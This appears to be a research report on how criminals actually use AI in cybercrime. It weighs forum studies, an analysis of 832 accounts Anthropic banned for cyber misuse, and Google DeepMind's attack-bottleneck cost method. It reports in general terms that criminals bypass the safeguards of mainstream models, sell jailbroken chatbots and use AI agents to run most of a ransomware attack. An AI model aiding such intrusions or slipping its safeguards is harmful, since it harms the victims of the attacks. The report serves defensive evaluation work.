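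The published costs don't show how much a criminal would save by using AI instead of buying the same work from other criminals. The median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the use of the model on one simulated target. It leaves out the cost of obtaining a comparable model without safeguards, choosing a victim, and making attempts that fail against real defenders. AISI also did not compare the figure with what criminals charge one another for this work.

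In these tests, a model could replace only specialists who work on the intrusion. The Last Ones ends when the attacker controls the network, and Zero Energy ends when the attacker gains administrative control of its research systems. A spy may have nearly everything they wanted by then, but a ransomware group still has to make a credible threat, negotiate, guide the victim through the payment (work that van Wegberg and colleagues did not find for sale) and move the money. The group might use a model in place of several intrusion specialists and still need everyone who does the other work.

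The Last Ones may also be a better guide to ordinary crime than Zero Energy. Criminals who want money can usually choose among many victims and have little reason to pick a well-secured one. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw more AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses. Zero Energy is more relevant to the few groups that attack large, well-defended companies, and to companies that have relied on being harder to attack than others.

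RAND's participants also poorly represent typical criminal customers, because they worked alone and could not rent tools, buy access or pay someone to finish a step they could not complete themselves. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, but the tasks that stopped RAND's novices may not be the ones that stop people who buy services.

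## How are criminals actually using AI?

Tests show what a model could do for a criminal, but evidence of what criminals actually do with AI comes mostly from criminal forums and AI companies' records of banned accounts. Two large recent studies of these sources seem to disagree. Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied forum discussions up to December 2025 and found that AI had disrupted very little. They summed up their advice to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic". Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious hacking. They concluded that AI was helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations.

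### What forum members do with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of crime forums and chat channels, for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read and classified 3,203 of these. The team drew 600 of those at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics, and used a language model to select the other 2,603, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding.

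About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but it was almost always wrong about what they contained. For example, it labelled 106 threads as cases of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, and the researchers had to discard those labels. Its picks also gave a misleading picture of the forums because they were mostly long discussions of coding, whereas the random samples contained far more common uses of AI that the model had missed entirely.

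Most of these common uses were in schemes that earn very little per attempt. Forum members used AI to fill websites with text to attract advertising revenue, run social media bots, write e-books and help with romance scams. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. They had depended on automation long before ChatGPT, and AI let people run them on a larger scale. But members who ran spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to companion chatbots.

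AI saved time for people who could already program, mainly on ordinary coding and often in their legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained much less because they couldn't tell which part of the code had gone wrong. They could also buy ready-made scripts from other members or get them for free. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover new software weaknesses or meaningfully improve malware.

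Chatbots marketed for crime attracted plenty of talk but hardly any reports of success. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Interest in such products fell from early 2024, and members turned to bypassing the safeguards on mainstream models. By late 2024 this frustrated them too, because most methods stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards make AI hard to use on a large scale, though they do not stop determined criminals.

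Much of their case rests on what they did not find. If AI were giving criminals large gains, they argue, the forums would contain guides to using it and people selling tools based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. They found almost no discussion of AI agents for running servers, managing botnets or cashing out. But people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it to themselves. The researchers also interpret one decline in discussion as a sign of success. Talk about automatically written articles peaked early and then fell, which they think happened because the methods had started to work well. Silence on a forum can therefore have opposite explanations. (The article writers did at least share their methods before they went quiet, and nobody seems to have done so for botnets or cashing out.)

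CrimeBB also covers only forums that anyone can join. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, included some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They analysed 163 threads from 21 forums, dated January to July 2025, and judged that about a third showed a high level of technical expertise. Even so, they concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that its use was confined to a small core of innovators. They found the threads with an AI search tool, so they may have missed some common uses, as the language model did in the Cambridge data. They also point out that skilled criminals may hold back what they know, and that some of the people who appear to be criminals on these forums are undercover security analysts.

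### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two scenarios, one for the most they thought AI might change and one for the least. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (a name from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*), one person uses AI agents in place of a network of specialists. Technical skill, which rented tools had made less important for years, becomes valuable again in this scenario, but it now means skill at managing AI systems.

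In the smaller change, "Vibercrime", criminals gradually adopt coding assistants. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive, though they lose part of the gain to checking the AI's work, and more beginners join in. But criminals still buy much the same services from one another and make money in much the same ways.

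A coding test is more informative about the Vibercrime scenario than about the Stand-Alone Complex. In Vibercrime, AI helps mainly with programming, which Hughes and colleagues consider a fairly marginal skill in most cybercrime. In the Stand-Alone Complex, AI also has to deal with customers, suppliers and payments, and a model could be excellent at coding without being able to do any of that.

The stages at which criminals discuss AI give a rough idea of which scenario is closer. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages, from building technical tools to laundering money, and searched about 373,000 posts and comments for AI terms. They found 1,102 that mentioned AI, 62% of them in the hacking community.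 Only eight were in the last two stages, exploiting bank accounts and laundering money. The communities in these stages are small, but at the dataset's average rate they would have had about 52 mentions.

This fits Vibercrime better than the Stand-Alone Complex, but counting mentions is an imperfect way to measure use. The count includes people who only link to a news story about a criminal chatbot, and it misses a money launderer who translates messages with ChatGPT but never talks about it. Hughes and colleagues saw small signs of both scenarios. Coding assistants had become minor productivity aids, and people who ran large numbers of bots were using AI to make the bots look more human. The researchers thought even the word "vibercriminal" might exaggerate how much had changed by the end of 2025.

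### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, so they could see what people did with AI whether or not they talked about it. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour. About 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, the agent that Sperisen and colleagues used to solve RAND's challenges.

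The most common use was preparing tools. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) had used Claude for this, nearly all of them to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. More than half had used it for collecting data from compromised computers. Some of these users may have been writing malware rather than carrying out a late stage of an attack, because a program that steals data has to include code for collecting it.

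Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so skill seemed to matter little. The company interprets this to mean that AI can now do advanced work inside a network for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves.

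### What the risk score measures

An account could get up to 35 points for the threat posed by its user, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. It could get up to 35 more for how much the model could help and how the user accessed it, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The score doesn't depend on what the user could have done without AI. Guru and colleagues sometimes describe their results as showing who gets the most "uplift", but an account could score high even if its user would otherwise have quickly bought equally good malware.

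The jump from 33% to 56% may also make the change look larger than it was, because many accounts could have been just below the line between low and medium risk. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (a figure invented for illustration), an increase of about 6 points in the average would produce the whole jump.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. If investigators find more evidence about an account, they may score it higher for intent or impact even though its user behaved no differently from earlier users. The activities changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use of AI to look for accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while its use to develop tools fell 12%. These changes are modest, but they are in the direction Anthropic describes.

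Guru and colleagues treat the use of AI for lateral movement as the strongest marker of a dangerous user. Accounts that used it this way scored 10.5 points higher on average than those that did not. Some of this difference probably comes from how the score is calculated, because points for impact depend partly on the harm an attack could do, and someone already moving around a victim's network can do a lot of it.

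To see how far skill predicts risk, the researchers compared each user's points for skill with the rest of their score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other points (0.28²). But Claude graded skill from users' prompts and use of tools, which must be difficult when an agent does most of the work. An expert who gives the agent a one-line instruction could look like a beginner. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If half the variation in each measure were random error, a true correlation of 0.56 would come out as 0.28.

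The choice of accounts affects the results as much as the scoring does. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. Bans also cut activity short. Someone banned for writing malware can't go on to use the same account inside a victim's network, so 6.5% may underestimate how many would have used AI at that stage. Much of the criminal value chain is also missing from the data. ATT&CK has no stage for laundering money, and Anthropic would have no reason to ban someone for asking Claude to translate a polite email to a customer.

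One of the accounts belonged to state-sponsored spies rather than ordinary criminals, and was part of a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It had the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its users had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of the attack without them.

### Do the two studies conflict?

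The studies asked different questions about different people:

| | Forum study | Study of banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public discussions | Activity on Claude |
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| People | Anyone who posts on an open forum | Users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail |
| Low-value fraud schemes | Included | Mostly left out |
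| How often attacks succeeded | No figures | No figures |

The forum study examines how much AI has changed a large population, most of whom may hardly use it, while Anthropic's examines what 832 people did with AI after choosing to use it for hacking. The nine communities on Dread alone had 50,761 user accounts, so 832 people would be less than 2% of that group. AI could have transformed the work of all 832 without changing the forums much.

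The studies' different dates explain at most part of the difference in their findings. Anthropic's second six months began around September 2025, so about half of that period overlaps with the forum data. AI agents improved quickly in early 2026, after the forum data ended, but the two studies already differed about agents before then. Hughes and colleagues saw very little use of them, while most of Anthropic's banned users had one. This may be partly because Claude Code is mainly a programming tool. A criminal can use it to write malware, as most of these users did, without automating any of the administrative work the forum researchers were looking for.

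The studies disagree mainly about how much AI helps people with little skill. Hughes and colleagues found that these people gained little from AI, while Anthropic believes that AI can do expert work for them. Neither study measured how often these people succeeded. A beginner who tried 16 techniques with Claude and failed at all of them would count as a wide-ranging attacker in Anthropic's data, but could also complain on a forum that AI was useless. RAND's results suggest that the answer changed during this period, because its novices gained little from 2025 chatbots but an agent solved the same challenges in April 2026.

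Anthropic's most common category, preparing tools, also overlaps with what criminals could already buy. Van Wegberg and colleagues found malware for sale on anonymous markets before 2018. The sellers that Jeannot and colleagues studied charged a fee to hide malicious programs from antivirus software. Almost two-thirds of the banned accounts had used Claude to disguise files or code, which is much the same job. This help was probably most useful to people without a good supplier.

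Some of the 574 accounts that developed tools may also have belonged to suppliers. A customer who writes one program for their own use and a seller who writes one for 500 buyers each count as one account. The 69% therefore doesn't show how many criminals ended up with tools that AI helped write.

### AI as a criminal service

A market for criminal AI products already existed in the first half of 2025, but it was unimpressive. Dupont and colleagues found 27 products in 50 threads, but only six came up in more than two. Some seemed unfinished, and others disappeared within months for lack of interest. Experienced members often dismissed them as ordinary chatbots with the safeguards bypassed. Buyers also worried that a service might be a police trap, or that its seller would secretly take whatever they stole with it. Criminal AI products thus had the same lemons problem as other criminal goods,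 and buyers might have done better to subscribe to an ordinary chatbot.

More recent evidence comes mostly from security companies, and it calls for caution because they sell protection against the threats they describe. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly debunked it.

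Sophos' *AI in the underground*, published in June 2026, is more cautious than most and notes that its researchers had not tested sellers' claims. It reports that people were selling access to mainstream models through shared accounts and advertising AI voice bots for phone fraud. Since January 2026, Sophos had also seen more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists, some from people already known for recruiting programmers and fraudsters. This suggests that using AI well was becoming a specialist skill that some criminals would rather pay for than learn.

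The number of posts advertising or discussing AI crime tools is a poor measure of the size of the market. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the anti-ransomware company Halcyon found 38 posts about these tools in December and 1,486 in February. The trade is unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months. Halcyon also mentions that bots automate distribution, so a few sellers could have produced a large share of the posts. Most of the products on offer were stolen accounts and mainstream models with their safeguards bypassed. These make AI cheaper or less restricted, but they don't give buyers the skill to use it.

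Another company, Bitsight, followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-related discussion on them grew by 45%, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7% and mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Police action and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions, so it is weak evidence that ransomware attacks halved. The 45% rise is equally weak evidence of how much criminals' use of AI has grown.

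Some people who sell skills have begun to worry about AI. Sophos found forum members who feared losing manual work such as writing malware and scripts. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes one who complained that AI would take money from people who write malware by hand and make the products worse. These fears are some of the most direct evidence that AI competes with services criminals already buy, since sellers are well placed to notice when they lose customers. But the fears don't prove that AI is taking sellers' work. Programmers in ordinary jobs have them too, and some of the sellers' customers may have left for other reasons.

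Prices would be better evidence. If customers were replacing programmers with AI, prices for simple malware work should fall, while prices for work that AI does badly should stay steady. None of these studies tracked prices over time. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking them for one AI service, making fake nude images, because a rising price would be a sign that safeguards were making the work harder.

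Safeguards may also matter less than they did when the forum study ended. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July 2026, reports that researchers saw limited access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change becoming smaller obstacles. Models that anyone can download were catching up with commercial ones, and hackers were getting used to adding AI to their existing methods instead of trying to automate everything. Bitsight also saw a sharp rise in mentions of downloadable models. But a researcher at the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because running a good model themselves takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

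### Is AI leading to more harm?

Data on harm should in principle settle the disagreement between the two studies, but the available figures rarely separate AI's effect from other causes. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at around 1.4%.

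Although the percentage held steady, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The 2026 figure may still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws. The increase doesn't necessarily come from criminals using AI, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and attackers can exploit published flaws without it. The count also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw led to. One flaw built into a popular rented tool could do more damage than hundreds that a few people exploit by hand.

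Financial figures have similar problems. People reported more than $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025, equivalent to about 5% of the more than $17 billion lost to cyber fraud. AI's actual effect could be larger or smaller, because victims often don't notice when criminals use AI and some of the crimes would have happened without it. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that scams using AI are larger and more profitable. AI may be the reason, but successful scammers can also afford better tools and may have been earning more before they started using AI.

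In the JadePuffer attack, one person used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, according to research by the cloud security company Sysdig, reported by Axios. The agents wrote the code to break in, stole data and negotiated with the victim. Van Wegberg and colleagues did not find negotiation for sale. A Sysdig specialist thought that someone with no ransomware skills could do the same as the attacker.

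The agents seem to have done much worse at the parts of an attack that bring in money. The researcher at Expel noticed that the AI might have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that it had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. A victim who paid would have got nothing back, and the attacker might never have received the payment.

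## How are bottlenecks identified, and does the answer change when services are for sale?

The person behind the JadePuffer attack automated most of an intrusion but may still have had no way to get paid. If that is common, better intrusion tools will lead to more break-ins without bringing criminals much more money. Evaluators therefore want to know which stages of a crime limit attackers, so they can test AI on those stages.

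The most detailed published method for identifying bottlenecks comes from Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They think the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could sharply cut the cost of stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, where economists price the same basket of goods every year. In this method, the basket contains types of attack, and the price of each is the cost of carrying it out.

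### Four steps

The first step is to choose which types of attack to study. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 records of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with breach reports from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and a public list of major incidents. They favoured types of attack that were common, could do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, and chose seven: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites.

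The 12,000 records appear to come from Google's monitoring of how known "advanced persistent threat" groups used its Gemini models. That term usually means hackers who work for or with a government, so the records are a poor guide to ordinary criminals. The third criterion also favors attacks that AI seems likely to help, so the basket could exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

The seven types are also technical methods, whereas van Wegberg and colleagues started from ways of making money. Phishing can lead to bank fraud, ransomware or spying, and each requires different work after the victim clicks.

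The second step is to look for bottlenecks, which Rodriguez and colleagues describe as stages that significantly hinder the attacker and so give defenders a better chance of stopping the attack. They used Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks to list candidate bottlenecks, then surveyed experts to check the list.

In the third step, evaluators design tests for those stages. The tests should measure how long the model takes compared with a person or non-AI tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it could repeat the task against many targets.

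The last step is to combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model. A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues propose this score but don't give one for any model. They report success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall. Success rates are hard to convert into costs, because a model that solves 40% of the challenges at some stage has not necessarily made that stage 40% cheaper. The attacker may save almost all of the cost if failures are quick and harmless, since they can keep trying, but may save nothing if an expert has to check every answer.

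### Thirteen attacks at Google's prices

For the survey, ten offensive-security specialists at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 attacks. The researchers looked for attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level spying. The 13 included the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, and data breaches at Target, Equifax and Marriott.

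Each specialist read a detailed account of two attacks and estimated what every stage would require if a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. They gave one range for working days and another for direct expenses such as hardware. For seven attacks, two specialists made estimates, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. For the other six, one specialist made the estimates and a second commented anonymously.

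The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 a day. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources needed for the attack.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
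| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares seem to be averages over all 13 attacks. They add up to about 100%, and four of them are below 10%, which would be impossible if they covered only the attacks where the stage was a bottleneck. The dollar figures may cover only those attacks, so it isn't safe to calculate one column from the other.

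Most of the apparent cost of the final stage, actions on objectives, comes from the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, in which spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Without SolarWinds, the stage's average cost drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share of an attack's cost drops from 17.6% to 11%. The change in share implies that the final stage made up about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds.

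The other figures also depend on very few cases. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks, or 69%. These were not a random sample of major attacks, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 87%. In four major data breaches, the researchers found bottlenecks spread more evenly across the stages.

The 10% threshold is low for a chain with seven stages, because if all the stages cost the same, each would make up 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, an average of 2.6 per attack.

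A stage's share of the cost also doesn't show how often it stops attackers. Suppose a stage takes one day, but attackers fail at it 19 times out of 20, and each failure alerts the victim. It would stop most attackers but make up a tiny part of the cost of a successful attack. The survey probably misses stages like this, because all 13 attacks had got past them. The specialists also knew from the start what had worked, so their estimates probably leave out much of the time attackers spend on ideas that fail.

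### Eleven out of fifty

Rodriguez and colleagues tested AI on the bottlenecks with 50 challenges from a company called Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: one of the 12 hard ones, four of the 28 medium ones, four of the eight easy ones and both of the simplest, which checked only that it could follow basic instructions.

The model's success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software weaknesses. These percentages come from small groups of challenges. The exact figure for exploitation, 6.25%, is what one success in 16 would give. The model often made simple typing errors in commands or got stuck trying small variations on a standard approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster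 and at larger scale.

The test's limits may have caused some of the failures. The model could enter only 30 commands per challenge, which left little room to recover from a typing error. By comparison, the agent that investigated the Wiz incident took about 500 actions.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that this later model reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, but not the "critical" level above it. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model yet in October 2026 and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. The model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026), and Google offered it first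 to vetted defenders. That score can't be compared with the 22% from 2025 because the tests are different. But models from other companies have also gone from failing short puzzles to breaking into whole simulated networks.

The survey has gone out of date more slowly than the benchmark because, like the control group in RAND's trial, it measured what people can do without AI. But its figures can still become outdated if something attackers once had to make goes on sale.

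### When a stage is for sale

The Google expert in the survey does all the work in-house. A criminal who can buy part of it has a different baseline, as the buyer of stage A did in the earlier worked example. Under the 10% definition, a single purchase can also change which of the other stages count as bottlenecks.

Suppose an attack has the average costs from the survey, so weaponisation takes 36 of about 100 units. One criminal does everything alone. Another buys weaponisation for 3 units. A third also buys it, but must spend 60 units on business work not priced in the survey, such as customer service and moving money. The 3 and the 60 are invented. Shares of at least 10% are in italics.

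| Stage | Does everything alone | Buys weaponisation | Buys weaponisation and pays for business work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | *35.9%* | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Reconnaissance | *19.2%* | *28.4%* | *15.1%* |
| Actions on objectives | *17.6%* | *26.1%* | *13.8%* |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | *14.5%* | 7.7% |
| Delivery | 8.3% | *12.3%* | 6.5% |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Installation | 3.2% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
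| Business work | – | – | *47.1%* |

For the second criminal, weaponisation is no longer a bottleneck, but exploitation and delivery now are, even though they are no harder than before. When the total includes business work, exploitation and delivery fall below 10% again, and the largest bottleneck lies outside the attack chain. AI that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the first criminal's total costs by 18%, while halving the purchase price would save the second criminal about 2%.

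Anything a seller can copy can plausibly be priced far below what it cost to make, since 1,000 customers paying $207 each could cover $206,700 of labour. Hughes and colleagues point out that most cybercrime relies on code, templates and scripts that already circulate among criminals, who rarely if ever discover new classes of software weakness themselves. In some cases, attackers get the expensive part for free. WannaCry spread with the help of code that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed, and that another group had published online a few weeks earlier. The cost of having a Google specialist develop such code is therefore a poor estimate of what the attackers spent.

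In-house costs make more sense for an attack like Stuxnet, whose creators needed tools for one very unusual target and could hardly have bought them on a forum. But the survey's selection of attacks is skewed towards such cases. Only two of the 13, the theft of card details from the retailer Target and the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, were clearly carried out by ordinary criminals for money. WannaCry also demanded ransoms, but the US and British governments blamed North Korea for it.

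A stage can be a bottleneck for the seller but not for the customer. Rodriguez and colleagues list generating enough traffic as a bottleneck in attacks that flood a website. Akyazi and colleagues found that botnets and traffic, including these attacks, were among the most traded services on Hack Forums. A customer who rents such an attack pays a fee, and the seller finds the computers that send the traffic.

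The error can also go the other way, because some work is cheap to do but hard to buy. Suppose guiding a ransomware victim through the payment takes two days. At Google's rate, this would cost about $4,000, which is less than 2% of the average for weaponisation and almost certainly below the 10% threshold. Yet van Wegberg and colleagues found no one selling such customer support. A group without a trustworthy person to do the job could lose the ransom, even though the work costs very little.

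The survey also didn't measure how hard it is to find people to trust, since a Google specialist can rely on colleagues. This may be much harder for criminals, but it hasn't stopped them from organising. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) treats it as a paradox that cybercrime became a specialised industry, with its own coders, managers and street criminals, although its members have so little reason to trust each other. Work that is hard to outsource today may therefore become easier to outsource if criminals find new ways to vet partners or guarantee deals.

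### What defenders can do with the answer

Rodriguez and colleagues designed the method to help defenders decide where to spend money, and Google DeepMind (2025) presents it the same way. Much of this criticism therefore faults the method for not doing something it was not designed to do. The in-house costs of a skilled team are useful information for a company worried about state-backed spies. Rodriguez and colleagues also meant the basket and the bottlenecks to be updated as attackers change. Their tests already compare AI with non-AI tools, so the framework does not rule out a comparison with the price of a criminal service.

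But the division of labour also affects which defences are worth paying for. Suppose one defence adds $10,000 to the cost of developing an attack tool, and another adds $50 to the cost of each attack. If a group develops its own tool and attacks 20 victims, the first defence adds $10,000 to its costs and the second adds $1,000, so the first looks ten times as effective. Suppose instead that a seller develops the tool for 1,000 customers, who attack 20 victims each. The seller can spread the $10,000 over 20,000 attacks, so the first defence adds only 50 cents to each. The second still adds $50, so a defender who relied on in-house costs would choose the wrong defence.

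Interest in bottlenecks has spread beyond Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that AI companies look for the points in an attack where AI could meaningfully help attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists bottleneck analysis among the foundational work that researchers still need to do. It also calls for a shared dataset that traces how particular capabilities led to harm in past attacks, including financially motivated ones. Such a dataset could correct the survey's bias towards spying and sabotage, but three of the four high-profile attacks that the agenda gives as examples (Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds) were already among Google's 13.

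The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapts its diagram of the attack chain from Rodriguez and colleagues. Like theirs, its account ends when attackers steal data or destroy systems, before a criminal is paid.

### Bottlenecks in a criminal business

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, begin with the business instead of the attack. They compare cybercriminals to entrepreneurs who are trying to start and expand a technology company, and use case studies to explain why some crimes grow while others fail. Their account has six parts:

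1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Phishing for bank passwords, for example, needs people who bank online.
2. Barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or equipment, keep newcomers out.
3. Pathways to scale allow a crime to grow beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks slow that growth.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective, which lets the crime continue.
6. Saturation eventually limits growth, for example when criminals compete for the same resources.

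A bottleneck here is something that stops a working crime from getting bigger, whereas in the Google survey it is something that makes an attack expensive to carry out once. Writing a phishing kit may be the most expensive part of starting a phishing service, but the author can copy the finished kit at almost no cost, so writing it does little to limit growth. Answering customers' questions is easier, but the work increases with every new customer. If each customer needs half an hour of help a month, ten customers take up five hours. The 10,000 users that investigators uncovered at LabHost would take up 5,000 hours, enough to keep about 30 people in full-time work. (The half hour is an assumption, and LabHost may have needed much less.)

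Hughes and colleagues use the same six-part account, and the "boring" work they see as a key barrier to growth is a bottleneck of this kind. *Crime is boring* describes how poorly paid contractors now do this tedious maintenance. Pricing their time at $2,000 a day would greatly overstate what the work costs. But cheap work can still limit a business if people won't keep doing it, and Hughes and colleagues note that the shift to selling services left many of these workers bored, overworked and underpaid. When they burn out, the services they maintain can disappear.

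Cashing out is harder to classify. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (2020) describes spending illegal money without drawing attention as a major bottleneck. Van Wegberg and colleagues found high cash-out sales, but this doesn't necessarily mean that criminals can easily buy help with that problem. Much of the trade was in card details or instructions, and someone who turns a stolen card into cash still has to explain where the cash came from. High sales can also be a sign that many criminals struggle with the same step. Prices and waiting times would be better evidence of whether help is easy to buy, but the marketplace study did not measure these for money laundering.

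Criminals also have trouble raising money to get started. A summary of *Silicon den* on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares cybercrime to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang can't sell shares or raise venture capital, so it has to pay for new projects out of its profits. It therefore matters when costs fall due, which the survey's totals don't show. Few new gangs could spend $206,700 on development before earning anything, but many could afford $249 for a month of LabHost. Renting would help them get started even if it cost more in the long run.

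Competition can limit the effect of AI in a way that tests of a single attacker would miss. Suppose ten groups break into vulnerable servers and each can take over 60 a month, for a total of 600. AI then doubles each group's capacity to 120, but there are only 1,000 vulnerable servers to be found each month. The total rises by 67% instead of 100%, and if AI doubled capacity again, it would not rise at all. A test that gave one model one server would show only that the model worked faster. (AI could also raise the limit by finding more servers that are vulnerable, and the example leaves that out.)

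The entrepreneurial account comes from case studies and gives no common measure for comparing bottlenecks, so an evaluator can't use it to judge how much more cashing out matters than weaponisation. It is also so flexible that someone could explain almost any crime that stopped growing by picking whichever of the six parts fits. Anderson and colleagues claim only that it "may help predict" which new crimes will succeed. Ben Collier co-wrote both this paper and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement about the importance of business work is not independent confirmation.

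If the account is right, some of the AI capabilities that matter to criminals are ordinary office skills. Hughes and colleagues suggest that criminal businesses could adopt the same products that legitimate companies use for project management, finance and server administration. Dangerous-capability evaluations are unlikely to cover these skills, because nearly everyone who uses AI for such work is doing nothing wrong.

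## Can test scores be turned into estimates of harm?

A company deciding whether to release a model has test scores, but it needs to know how much harm the model might do. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to calculate that harm from the scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and Murray and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Google looked in its survey for the stages that cost attackers the most. SaferAI's method puts more weight on how likely each stage is to succeed, so it can identify a cheap stage at which most attackers fail.

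### Multiplying four factors

The method multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, as in the formula given earlier. If ten groups each try 200 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

An attack's chance of success depends on a series of steps. Multiplying separate test scores gives the wrong result when the steps are not independent, so the researchers ask for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. If 60% of attempts get into a network and 70% of those go on to gain control of it, then 42% of attempts do both, whether or not the steps are independent.

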